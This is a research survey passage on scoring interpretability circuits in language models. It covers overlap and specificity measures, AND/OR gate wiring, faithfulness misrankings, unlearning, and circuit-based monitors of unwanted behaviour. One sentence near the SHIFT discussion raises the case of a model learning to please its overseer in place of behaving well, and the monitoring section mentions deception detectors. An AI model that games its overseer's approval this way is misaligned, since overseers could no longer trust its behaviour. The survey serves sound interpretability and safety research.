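Sheng and Fu also tested whether results depend on how a graph represents attention heads. The joint version has one node for the inputs to a head's query and key, while the separate version has a node for each. The core circuit has neither kind of node, so they extracted it twice.

The study measured the share of available nodes selected in each graph, then ranked three training conditions by this share. Before reinforcement learning, the models had trained on atomic tasks only, on compositional tasks only, or on a curriculum that moved from atomic to compositional tasks. Joint and separate nodes gave similar shares, differing by an average of at most 0.024 at the main loss budget. The three conditions also ranked in the same order with either kind of node, for both graphs and both sets of training data.

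This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because two random rankings of three conditions agree completely one time in six. The agreement held at all five loss budgets, but the ranking changed. The curriculum models had the largest pruning graphs at the strictest budget, while the atomic-only models had the largest at the other four. In a further test on five levels of sparsity, joint and separate nodes agreed on all ten pairs for the support graph and nine of ten for the pruning graph. Two graphs of equal size may have no components in common, so none of these results shows that the methods recover the same circuit.

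Sheng and Fu recommend that studies of this kind state:

- which graph they report;
- the extraction rule and pruning threshold;
- how they score units and break ties;
- the random baseline;
- whether query and key nodes are joint or separate;
- the level of comparison that supports the claim;
- any control tests that limit the interpretation.

Applying these rules would have exposed the problem with the heads, but it would not determine which baseline to use. The evidence for the rules comes from one family of artificial tasks. The models also generalized poorly. After curriculum training and reinforcement learning, their accuracy was about 96% on familiar prompts but below 3% when the format changed or the proofs became deeper.

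### Consistency and specificity

Random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, and circuits for the wrong task are a harder one. When Sheng and Fu kept only the core circuits of the atomic tasks that make up a compositional task, the dense model retained 93% of its target predictions. It retained 77% with circuits from the wrong atomic tasks and 30% with random circuits of matching size and layers. Most of the advantage over random circuits therefore came from parts that also help with other tasks.

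In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard versions of a science exam. They used five language models with two to four billion parameters and two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP changes how gradients pass through the model to estimate effects more accurately.

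For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit contains every unit found in at least half of these per-example circuits. They then measured two properties:

- Reuse is the average share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It measures consistency.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

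| Units | Search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Coarse circuits were consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were specific but varied from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

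The raw reuse figures exaggerate the contrast, at least in the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 of 234 heads and MLPs. On IOI, about 22 of the 24 components that EAP-IG selects are MLPs, and the model has only 26 MLPs. If each example used a random 22 of them, every MLP would appear in about 85% of the circuits, so all 26 would pass the 50% threshold and reuse would be about 92%. Actual reuse in this model ranges from 91% to 100% across tasks. For neurons, random selection would give zero reuse, because each neuron would appear in only about 10% of circuits.

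The overlap between tasks has a similar explanation. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, two tasks' circuits typically share 20 or 21 components, and another two or three appear in only one of the circuits. Nearly all of these components are MLPs, and two random sets of 22 or 23 MLPs would share 19 or 20.

Li and Subramani used a control matched by size and type when they tested whether each circuit matters for its own task. But they drew the control from outside the circuit, and when a circuit contains most of the model's MLPs, too few remain for an exact match. Removing so many MLPs may also ruin every task, which would make any specificity gap small. The neuron results are less affected by these problems because the circuits are a much smaller fraction of the model.

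Li and Subramani repeated the tests with sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for latents, 29.7% for neurons, and about zero for heads and MLPs. However, latent circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. A larger dictionary did not noticeably change reuse on the three tasks they checked.

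IOI was an exception. Removing the 256 latents shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary between examples. A single list of latents for the whole task could therefore miss those that select the name, even if it covers every head in the published circuit.

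### Credit for a circuit that resembles every other

On average, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56 over heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. With an EAP-IG circuit as the reference, an EAP-IG circuit for a different task would usually score higher than a RelP circuit for the same task, so the score would mostly reflect which method produced the circuit.

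One remedy is to use the average overlap with other tasks' references as E in the correction. Suppose the four heads recovered in the invented example have a Jaccard index of 0.60 with the reference for their own task and an average of 0.56 with the references for other tasks. The corrected score is then (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09. The method may have found heads that the model uses, but the match is weak evidence that it found how the model does this task.

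However, a model may well use the same parts for many tasks, and a correct circuit would have to include them. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLPs and three heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Deleting everything that tasks share would make a circuit less complete, so it is better to report the ordinary score alongside the corrected one.

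Removing the parts that two circuits share does not always leave components specific to one task. Li and Subramani separately removed the components found in only one of two circuits. For addition, this reduced accuracy by 95% on the task itself and by 25% on the others. For the remaining five tasks, it harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

Sheng and Fu had more success with finer units. In their sparse model, they removed the neurons and attention-output channels that appeared in a compositional task's circuit but not in the circuits for the matching atomic tasks. Accuracy on the five compositional tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. The effect was less consistent in their other models, where some compositional tasks lost no accuracy.

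### Shared edges behind right and wrong answers

Even a model's correct and incorrect answers to the same question can have the same coarse circuit. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, depending on the prompt's format. In an ACDC analysis, the circuits for correct and incorrect answers shared all their primary edges. But in layer 25, one neuron was 5.0 times as active for the correct answer, and another was 4.0 times as active for the incorrect one.

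If this is right, comparing edges would give a Jaccard index of 1 and would not show what makes the answer wrong. That is plausible, since an edge only shows that one component affects another, and the same connection can carry different values.

The evidence is thin, however. Sandoval does not report how many edges counted as primary, what threshold ACDC used or how much overlap to expect by chance. A coarse graph with few edges could easily give complete overlap. The two neurons come from a layer with thousands, so some large differences are likely by chance, and Sandoval does not test whether either neuron changes the answer. The main experiments use one model. Only two of five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the proposed repair worked on one of those two. The main text also reports that a question-and-answer format always fails, but an appendix gives a prompt in that format as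 its example of one that always succeeds.

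## How much behaviour a partly correct circuit reproduces

An overlap score corrected for chance still gives every component equal weight. A method that finds three of four reference heads has a recall of 0.75 whichever head it missed. This is a fair measure of the recovered circuit's value only if each head contributes a quarter of the behaviour, and in many circuits the heads contribute unequally.

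### Series, parallel and additive wiring

Suppose a behaviour depends on four components. If they work in series, each passes its result to the next, so leaving out any one removes the behaviour. If they work in parallel and any two are enough, a circuit with two of them reproduces the behaviour as well as a circuit with three or four.

| Components kept | Series | Additive | Parallel, any two suffice |
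|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Proportional credit is correct only in the additive case. Most circuits probably mix the three cases. In the invented example, suppose that H1 and H2 do the same job and either is enough. Suppose also that the circuit fails without H4, and that H3 adds the last 20% of performance.

| Head missed | Recall | Behaviour reproduced |
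|---|---|---|
| H1 or H2 | 0.75 | 100% |
| H3 | 0.75 | 80% |
| H4 | 0.75 | 0% |

The method in the example missed H4, so on these assumptions its circuit would reproduce none of the behaviour.

In real models, removing one component from a series usually doesn't block the signal completely. Other components can carry part of it past the gap through the residual stream, and backup heads can take over, as they do when the name movers in GPT-2 small are removed.

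Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe these patterns as logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. (A different group found the two IOI subgraphs with few shared edges.) In an AND gate, the receiving component affects the output only if all its senders are present. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough, and in an ADDER gate the senders' contributions add up.

In their toy circuit, A1 and A2 feed B1 through an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed B2 through an OR gate, and C adds B1 and B2, which makes six edges. A method that misses only the edge from A3 to B2 loses none of the behaviour, but one that misses only the edge from A1 to B1 loses everything B1 contributes. Both methods find five of the six edges, so both have a recall of 0.83.

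The smallest fully faithful circuit therefore needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and just one edge from each OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues also measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how far performance falls. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate, because cutting one edge disables an AND gate, while an OR gate keeps working until all its edges are cut. So a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will tend to leave out backup routes through OR gates, which lowers its recall against any reference that lists them.

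### What a score would need to know about the wiring

Valuing an incomplete circuit exactly requires knowing how much behaviour every subset of the reference reproduces. Four heads have a manageable 16 subsets, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

Running two tests on each component takes less compute. Noising replaces the component's activation with a corrupted one during a normal run, and denoising restores its normal activation during a corrupted run.

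| Wiring | Effect of corrupting one component | Effect of restoring one component |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Large | None |
| Parallel, any one suffices | None | Large |
| Additive | Moderate | Moderate |
| Parallel, any two of four suffice | None | None |

Chen, Yang and colleagues build their method on this contrast. They run one circuit search with noising and another with denoising. Edges that only the noising search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the denoising search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. They report that in language models, OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different necessary functions. If one search is stricter than the other, the method mislabels some ADDER edges as AND or OR.

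The last row of the table is a harder case because any two of the four routes suffice. Corrupting one route leaves three, which is enough, and restoring one gives only one, which is too few. Neither test shows an effect, so all four routes look irrelevant. A greedy search such as ACDC would do better. It could delete two routes without harm, fail to delete a third, and return the remaining two. Their recall would be 0.5 even though they reproduce the whole behaviour.

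### Swapping parts of a known circuit

Geng and colleagues measured how quickly behaviour degrades by altering the reference circuits for fourteen tasks. Four of the tasks have published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than (the later-year task) and acronyms in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in a small attention-only model. The other ten come from InterpBench. For each task, they replaced randomly chosen reference components with an equal number from outside the circuit. They swapped either a single component or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the reference, generally with 30 random versions of each.

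Each circuit's score, Q, is the share of answers on which it agrees with the intact model, including answers the model gets wrong. Q is computed on 100 prompts set aside for scoring. The circuit runs on each prompt three times, and each time the activations outside it are replaced with those from a different prompt. On Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of completions that give a later year.

The table gives the average Q in per cent for the four published circuits and three of the ten from InterpBench.

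| Task | Size | Reference | One swap | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Greater-Than | 235 edges | 99.7 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.0 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.7 | 79.3 | – | 79.3 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 27.0 |
| InterpBench 113 | 587 edges | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 91.0 | 58.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
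| InterpBench 97 | 127 edges | 100.0 | 97.3 | 74.7 | 54.4 | 29.1 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| InterpBench 111 | 112 edges | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

On the other seven InterpBench tasks, average Q was between 36% and 52% after a 20% swap and between 4% and 21% after a 50% swap.

A circuit with 20% of its parts swapped has a precision and recall of 0.8. For most of these tasks, those scores overstate how much behaviour remains. The IOI circuit falls to 66%. If it is choosing between the two names in the prompt, guessing would agree with the model about half the time, so after correcting for guessing, the circuit keeps only about a third of the reference's performance.

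Swapping 5% of the edges also affects tasks very differently, lowering the score by 25 points on task 97 and by less than three on task 113. This may be partly because the InterpBench references include inactive edges, which a swap can remove without any effect. Task 111 hardly changes, perhaps because the model gives the same answer at most positions.

The acronym circuit comes closest to proportional credit. With six, four and two of its eight heads left, it keeps 79%, 56% and 31% of the reference's agreement. But these are averages over random swaps, and an average can look proportional even when no individual circuit's result is. The average after one swap would also be 79.3% if seven of the heads made no difference and losing the eighth cut agreement to about 21%.

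The experiment shows that the relation between overlap and behaviour varies too much between tasks for a single rate to convert one into the other. It does not isolate the effect of omitting a component, because every swap also adds a component that might interfere.

### How often faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If overlap is a poor guide to behaviour, researchers could rank circuits by faithfulness instead. Geng and colleagues tested this on pairs of their altered circuits, measuring faithfulness by KL divergence on a separate set of 100 prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher faithfulness.

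| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench (range over ten tasks) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

The columns show what replaced the activations outside the circuit in the faithfulness measurements. Q also uses resampling. With zeros, faithfulness did no better than chance at identifying the better circuit on Greater-Than, and when it scored the wrong circuit higher, that circuit's Q was 25.5 points lower on average.

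Errors are much smaller under resampling. On the four published tasks, the median loss was one point, and only 12% of misranked pairs involved a loss of five points or more. For a task with one answer per prompt, Q comes from 300 runs, so one point is a difference of three answers. Many of these reversals may therefore be noise between two nearly equal circuits. Under zeros, the median loss was 14 points, and 65% of misranked pairs involved a loss of five or more.

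Geng and colleagues also compared circuits returned by search methods. On the four published tasks under resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 15.9% of pairs from EAP in the wrong order, 24.4% from EAP-IG, 20.6% from ACDC and 13.2% from Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. These rates are higher than those for the altered circuits, but the average loss was only about one to two points. Error rates were similar when faithfulness was measured by logit difference or probability difference.

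All of these figures treat Q as the truth, but Q itself relies on resampling. Running a circuit alone requires replacing the rest of the model with something, so there is no neutral measure to check against. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that testing with zeros and testing with resampling give different results about which circuits are good. It counts against zeros only if resampling is the better test. It is reasonable to think so, because zeros can push a component far outside its normal range, but Q does not prove it.

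### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". Replacing everything outside a circuit is supposed to remove the rest of the model's contribution to the answer. But the retained components also take input from the replaced parts, so they compute on signals they would not normally receive on that prompt. One circuit may perform better than another under the replacements without being a better account of the intact model.

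To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search methods' circuits. In each pair, the Q scores differed by at least half a point, and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. They then

1. grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them;
2. chose a random subset of these groups, starting with 80% of them;
3. gave those connections the signals they carry when the intact model runs on the same prompt, and left all other replacements as they were;
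4. checked whether faithfulness now preferred the circuit with the higher original Q;
5. repeated this with ten subsets at each of five sizes, down to 5% of the groups;
6. retested every successful subset on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one subset corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, a subset at the 5% level was enough. This subset typically restored the inputs of a single component, with a median of 17 connections.

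These results show that a small change of context can change which circuit looks more faithful, but they are weaker evidence that restoring the context corrects the ranking in general. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and many pairs were already close, so some subsets might have reversed the order regardless of the signals they supplied. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. It would also help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The held-out check rules out some lucky results, especially at the 5% level, where 12 of the 72 pairs corrected on the first set of prompts failed on the second.

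Scoring circuits by restoration is no better, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed, and restoring all of them would be the same as running the full model.

### When low overlap is not a mistake

A circuit can also share few parts with the reference and still reproduce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found one example, the two IOI subgraphs with a Jaccard index of 4.1%, and proved a theorem about when this can happen. The theorem concerns two sets of edges, A and B, that overlap little, and the sum of each set's estimated contributions to the logits. Suppose that on every prompt the two sums differ by at most δ for any token, and that the right answer leads every other by at least γ. Moving from A to B can change this lead by at most 2δ, so the answer stays the same if δ < γ/2.

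The theorem assumes that contributions add up, that the model is approximately linear near each prompt and, more importantly, that two matching sets exist. It explains why both circuits would work, but not how common such pairs are. They may be common in trained models, since the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had different edges but worked on each other's prompts.

In very small networks, researchers can count the alternatives by checking every candidate, as Méloux and colleagues did in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They tried locating a circuit and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm and then looking for where the network implements it. Neither approach gave a unique answer at either step. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) starts from this result and describes the source of such a network's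 behaviour as non-identifiable.

A series of posts that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* repeated the exercise on a small MLP trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers listed every choice of neurons to keep and, for each choice, the possible sets of edges between them. Several choices of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor using inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10, clearly separated the two best candidates. Counterfactual tests may have singled out one set of neurons, but the best sets of edges between those neurons all still had the same score.

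XOR is an extreme case, because four inputs with a yes-or-no answer allow only 16 functions, so different subcircuits will often compute the same one. A subcircuit is much less likely to match a language task by accident, although a language model also has vastly more subcircuits. The XOR result still helps in choosing the units of a score. If researchers can identify the right neurons by testing but cannot tell their edge variants apart, they have grounds for penalising a method for the wrong neurons, but not for the wrong edges.

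### Whether an equivalent circuit deserves full credit

One policy is to give full marks to any circuit that reproduces the behaviour. The main argument is that a trained model's reference circuit may not be the only circuit that works, so marking down other working circuits rewards methods for repeating the choices of an earlier analysis. The reference also may not be the best circuit of its size. On docstring completion, the published circuit agrees with the model on 34.0% of answers, while the circuits from Edge-SP average 37.2%.

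A researcher who knows several valid circuits could score a method against whichever is closest:

score = max J(C, R), taken over all valid references R

where J is the Jaccard index. A method that returned the second IOI subgraph would then score 1 instead of 0.041. But nobody has a full list of valid circuits for a trained model, so a new one would still lose marks until someone tested it.

The opposite policy gives full marks only for the reference. The case for it is strongest in constructed models, where researchers know the mechanism and want to test whether a method can recover it. Behaviour alone is a poor test of this, because other circuits can get a higher behavioural score than the known answer. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks that Geng and colleagues used, circuits from EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the reference, and on the tenth both scored 100%. Part of this advantage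 may come from the inactive edges in the references, which leave EAP-IG room to include more edges that help.

Two circuits with the same behaviour can also imply different predictions about the model. Suppose a model has two parallel routes and a method returns only one of them. That circuit reproduces every answer, but anyone who took it for the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear when they removed that route from the model. A reference that lists both routes correctly implies that the behaviour would remain.

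For constructed models, full credit should therefore go only to the reference, after researchers have removed its inactive edges. The rule should be more lenient for trained models because their references are less certain. An alternative circuit for a trained model could get full credit if it matches the model under more than one kind of replacement and on new prompts, and if removing parts of it from the intact model has the expected effects. A circuit that reproduces the answers but fails the removal test should get credit only for sufficiency. The second IOI subgraph would get only this credit, since the model failed at the task when Chen and colleagues removed just the first.

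## Whether partial recovery is useful for safety work

A circuit that earns credit only for sufficiency may still be all that a researcher needs, depending on how they plan to use it. Someone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour can tolerate different mistakes from someone who wants to show that the model does not have it, so a score for safety work should start from the consequences of each mistake.

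### Weighting errors by cost

Suppose the reference circuit has four components, and the penalty is 10 for each missed component and 1 for each false one. Circuit A misses one component and adds no false ones, so its penalty is 10, while Circuit B finds all four but adds five false ones, for a penalty of 5.

| Circuit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 10 |
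| B | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 5 |

F1 prefers A, while the stated costs prefer B. F1 counts a miss and a false inclusion equally, and B has five errors to A's one. On cost, B is better whenever a miss costs more than five times as much as a false inclusion. A weighted version of F1 can reflect this:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false inclusions]

With β = 2, a miss counts four times as much as a false inclusion, and the scores are 0.79 for A and 0.80 for B.

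Adding up fixed penalties also has a weakness. If the model has 12 heads, a method that returns all of them makes eight false inclusions, for a penalty of 8, and so scores better than circuit A, even though a researcher who deleted everything the method returned would destroy the model. For that use, the penalty for a false inclusion should rise with the number already made. Penalties should also vary between components where researchers know that some matter more, and a misdescribed role needs a penalty too.

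### Removing an unwanted behaviour

When researchers delete a recovered circuit to remove a behaviour, a missed part matters if it can produce the behaviour on its own, as a backup head can. It matters much less if it only works in series with a part they delete. Deleting parts wrongly included in the circuit damages the model's other abilities. So does deleting units that are too coarse, because removing a whole head also removes whatever else it does. The worst mistake about a component's role is getting the sign of its effect wrong, because deleting a component that suppresses the behaviour would make the behaviour stronger.

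Disabling a behaviour does not seem to require finding one particular circuit. In the copying experiments of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the extracted circuit cut accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. These circuits overlapped only partly, so removing any one of several quite different sets of edges was enough to disable the behaviour. This result does not show whether the model's other abilities survived.

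Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a more selective kind of removal. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

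1. Find the circuit of latents that most affects the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each latent and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

They judged 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns below give the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy.

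| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents deleted | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neurons deleted | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
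| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender. In Gemma, the deletions alone raised accuracy on profession from 67.7% to only 76.0%, but retraining on the biased data raised it to 95.0% without restoring the bias.

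Marks and colleagues could not run the same procedure on neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced labels, which SHIFT never sees, to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender signal, and deleted as many neurons as SHIFT had deleted latents. Even with this extra information, the neuron version did much worse, and in Gemma it made the bias stronger. They attribute this to neurons being too coarse a unit to act on, since the ones most involved in gender also help to identify the profession. The comparison is not quite even, because the neuron version had no retraining step and one latent's direction may be spread over many neurons. Deleting more neurons might have worked better.

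This result did not require a complete account of either model. But Marks and colleagues needed balanced labels to test whether the removal had worked. Such labels may not exist in one of the cases that motivated their work, where "this pleases the overseer" and "this is good behaviour" fit the training data equally well.

### Whether to edit where the behaviour is found

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the place where a method locates a behaviour was a poor guide to where editing works. This is plausible because a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, and an edit in a later layer can override it without changing the place where the model stores it. Earlier studies often treated a successful edit as proof that they had found the right place. Hase and colleagues objected that such an edit does not show that the location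 was necessary or the best one available, or that stronger localisation leads to better edits.

Unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, has the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of the assumption that finding and modifying particular parameters removes knowledge effectively, and concluded that the assumption does not hold.

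Some failures may come from assigning a component the wrong role. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. When the researchers chose what to edit by tracing effects on the output, they changed a larger share of the weights in the extraction components than in the lookup components, which the paper argues makes the edits less robust. An extraction head belongs in the circuit, so a method that finds it deserves credit for location, but anyone who mistakes it for where the model stores the fact will edit the wrong component. The analysis relies on the researchers' own division of the model into lookup and extraction, so it is not independent evidence that their preferred edits target the right components.

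Some evidence also favours precise editing. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, located vectors in the weights of two language models that encode hundreds of concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial prompts.

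A location found by one method is a weak standard for judging another, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They continued training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split these people into six groups, and each group's data could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The models were meant to forget the data from three groups and keep the data from the other three.

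They then applied three existing unlearning methods, along with OracleGrad, which is given the location of the data to forget and edits only those weights. To compute the localisation score, they ranked the weights by how strongly each method targeted them. The score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere, and 0.5 is the score expected from random targeting. The results below are for email addresses in the smaller model, and the last two columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still reproduced.

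| Method | Localisation | Data to forget | Data to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

SimNPO made the models forget much of the data without targeting the right weights. It also lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

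To test whether the knowledge was gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model on other personal data and then prompted it 200 times for the forgotten details. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone and driver's licence numbers. Poor localisation therefore does not always leave knowledge that is easy to recover.

OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in its training objective, so location may not explain the whole gap between them. A fairer control would apply OracleGrad's objective to a random set of weights of the same size. The design also puts methods that choose whole components at a disadvantage, because the forget groups' weights make up about 15% of the eligible weights and are scattered at random. Even a perfect list of layers or matrices could not isolate them. Knowledge in an ordinary model may be more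 concentrated than this, or, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, it may not be very localised at all.

How well unwanted knowledge can be removed also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed. Models whose unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest consistently forgot more of it for a given loss of other knowledge. Two circuits from different models could therefore have the same precision and recall but differ greatly in how useful they are for planning a removal.

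Any edit guided by a circuit needs a control that makes the same edit elsewhere in the model. Seth and colleagues ran this control for fine-tuning by updating only 30% of the weights, chosen either by circuit or at random. Over 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average difference in accuracy between the two choices was −0.001. In one model, both kinds of restricted training disturbed general language modelling less than training all the weights did, and this protection came from updating fewer weights, not from which weights were chosen.

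### Monitoring for a behaviour

A monitor reads some of the model's activations and raises an alarm when the unwanted behaviour seems to be under way. If the behaviour's steps run in series, monitoring any one of them may be enough, so failing to recover the others can be harmless. Missing an alternative route is a bigger problem, because if the model uses one route 70% of the time and another 30%, even a perfect monitor on the first misses 30% of cases.

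False parts cause a monitor to raise false alarms, which can far outnumber the real ones when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but raises an alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. A million prompts would then produce 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The matched groups of latents that Klotz and colleagues tested responded to unchanged concepts far more than 1% of the time. Coarse units are less of a problem for monitoring than for removal, because reading a head's output does no damage and a small classifier can pick out one direction from it.

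A monitor that tracks the wrong thing can be very hard to notice. The SHIFT experiment is a useful test of this because its classifiers, like monitors, read a model's activations. On biographies like those in the training data, a gender detector and a profession detector give the same answers, so ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the mistake. On the balanced data, the original Pythia classifier's worst-group accuracy was only 24.4%. Inspecting the circuit exposed the problem, and the repaired classifier's worst-group accuracy was 89.0%.

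The concept bottleneck in the table is a simpler method that classifies each biography by its similarity to a set of concepts. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% on Pythia and 86.7% on Gemma. SHIFT scored higher on both models, so using the circuit helped. A classifier trained on balanced labels did slightly better than SHIFT. Circuits therefore seem most useful for monitoring when researchers lack examples that separate the signal they want from one that usually accompanies it. This evidence comes from one pair of professions and two fairly small models, and the inputs to a deception detector would be much more varied.

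Circuits can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the pitfalls of static localisation in post-training, the training a language model receives after its initial training. A monitor based on a circuit would need retesting whenever the developer updates the model.

### Directing further investigation

Errors do the least harm when researchers use a circuit only to decide what to examine next, because later tests can correct them. A false part wastes some time. A missed part matters only if nothing else in the circuit leads researchers to it, and a head is a good starting point even if the relevant latent is somewhere inside it. A wrong role is worse, since they may then test the wrong hypothesis.

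One way to score this use is to count the components a researcher has to check to find a correct one. If a list contains n components, k of them correct, and the researcher checks them in random order, this takes (n + 1)/(k + 1) checks on average. Every component in circuit A is correct, so the first check succeeds. Circuit B has four correct components out of nine, so it takes two checks on average. Picking heads at random from the whole 12-head model would take 2.6, so by this measure B is hardly better than having no circuit. B is still better than A for someone who needs to find all four correct components.

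Marks and colleagues give an example of a weak circuit that was still informative. They studied how models choose "has" or "have" after phrases such as "The girls that the teacher sees". To keep the circuits small enough to inspect, they accepted a faithfulness of only 0.21, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits suggested two pathways. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other carries this information past the intervening clause, using latents that detect where the clause ends.

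These circuits would score badly on any measure of how much behaviour they reproduce. They still gave specific hypotheses to test, and Marks and colleagues found that a similar circuit handles "The secretaries near the cars". The circuits do not show whether the missing four fifths of the performance comes from the same two pathways or from something else.

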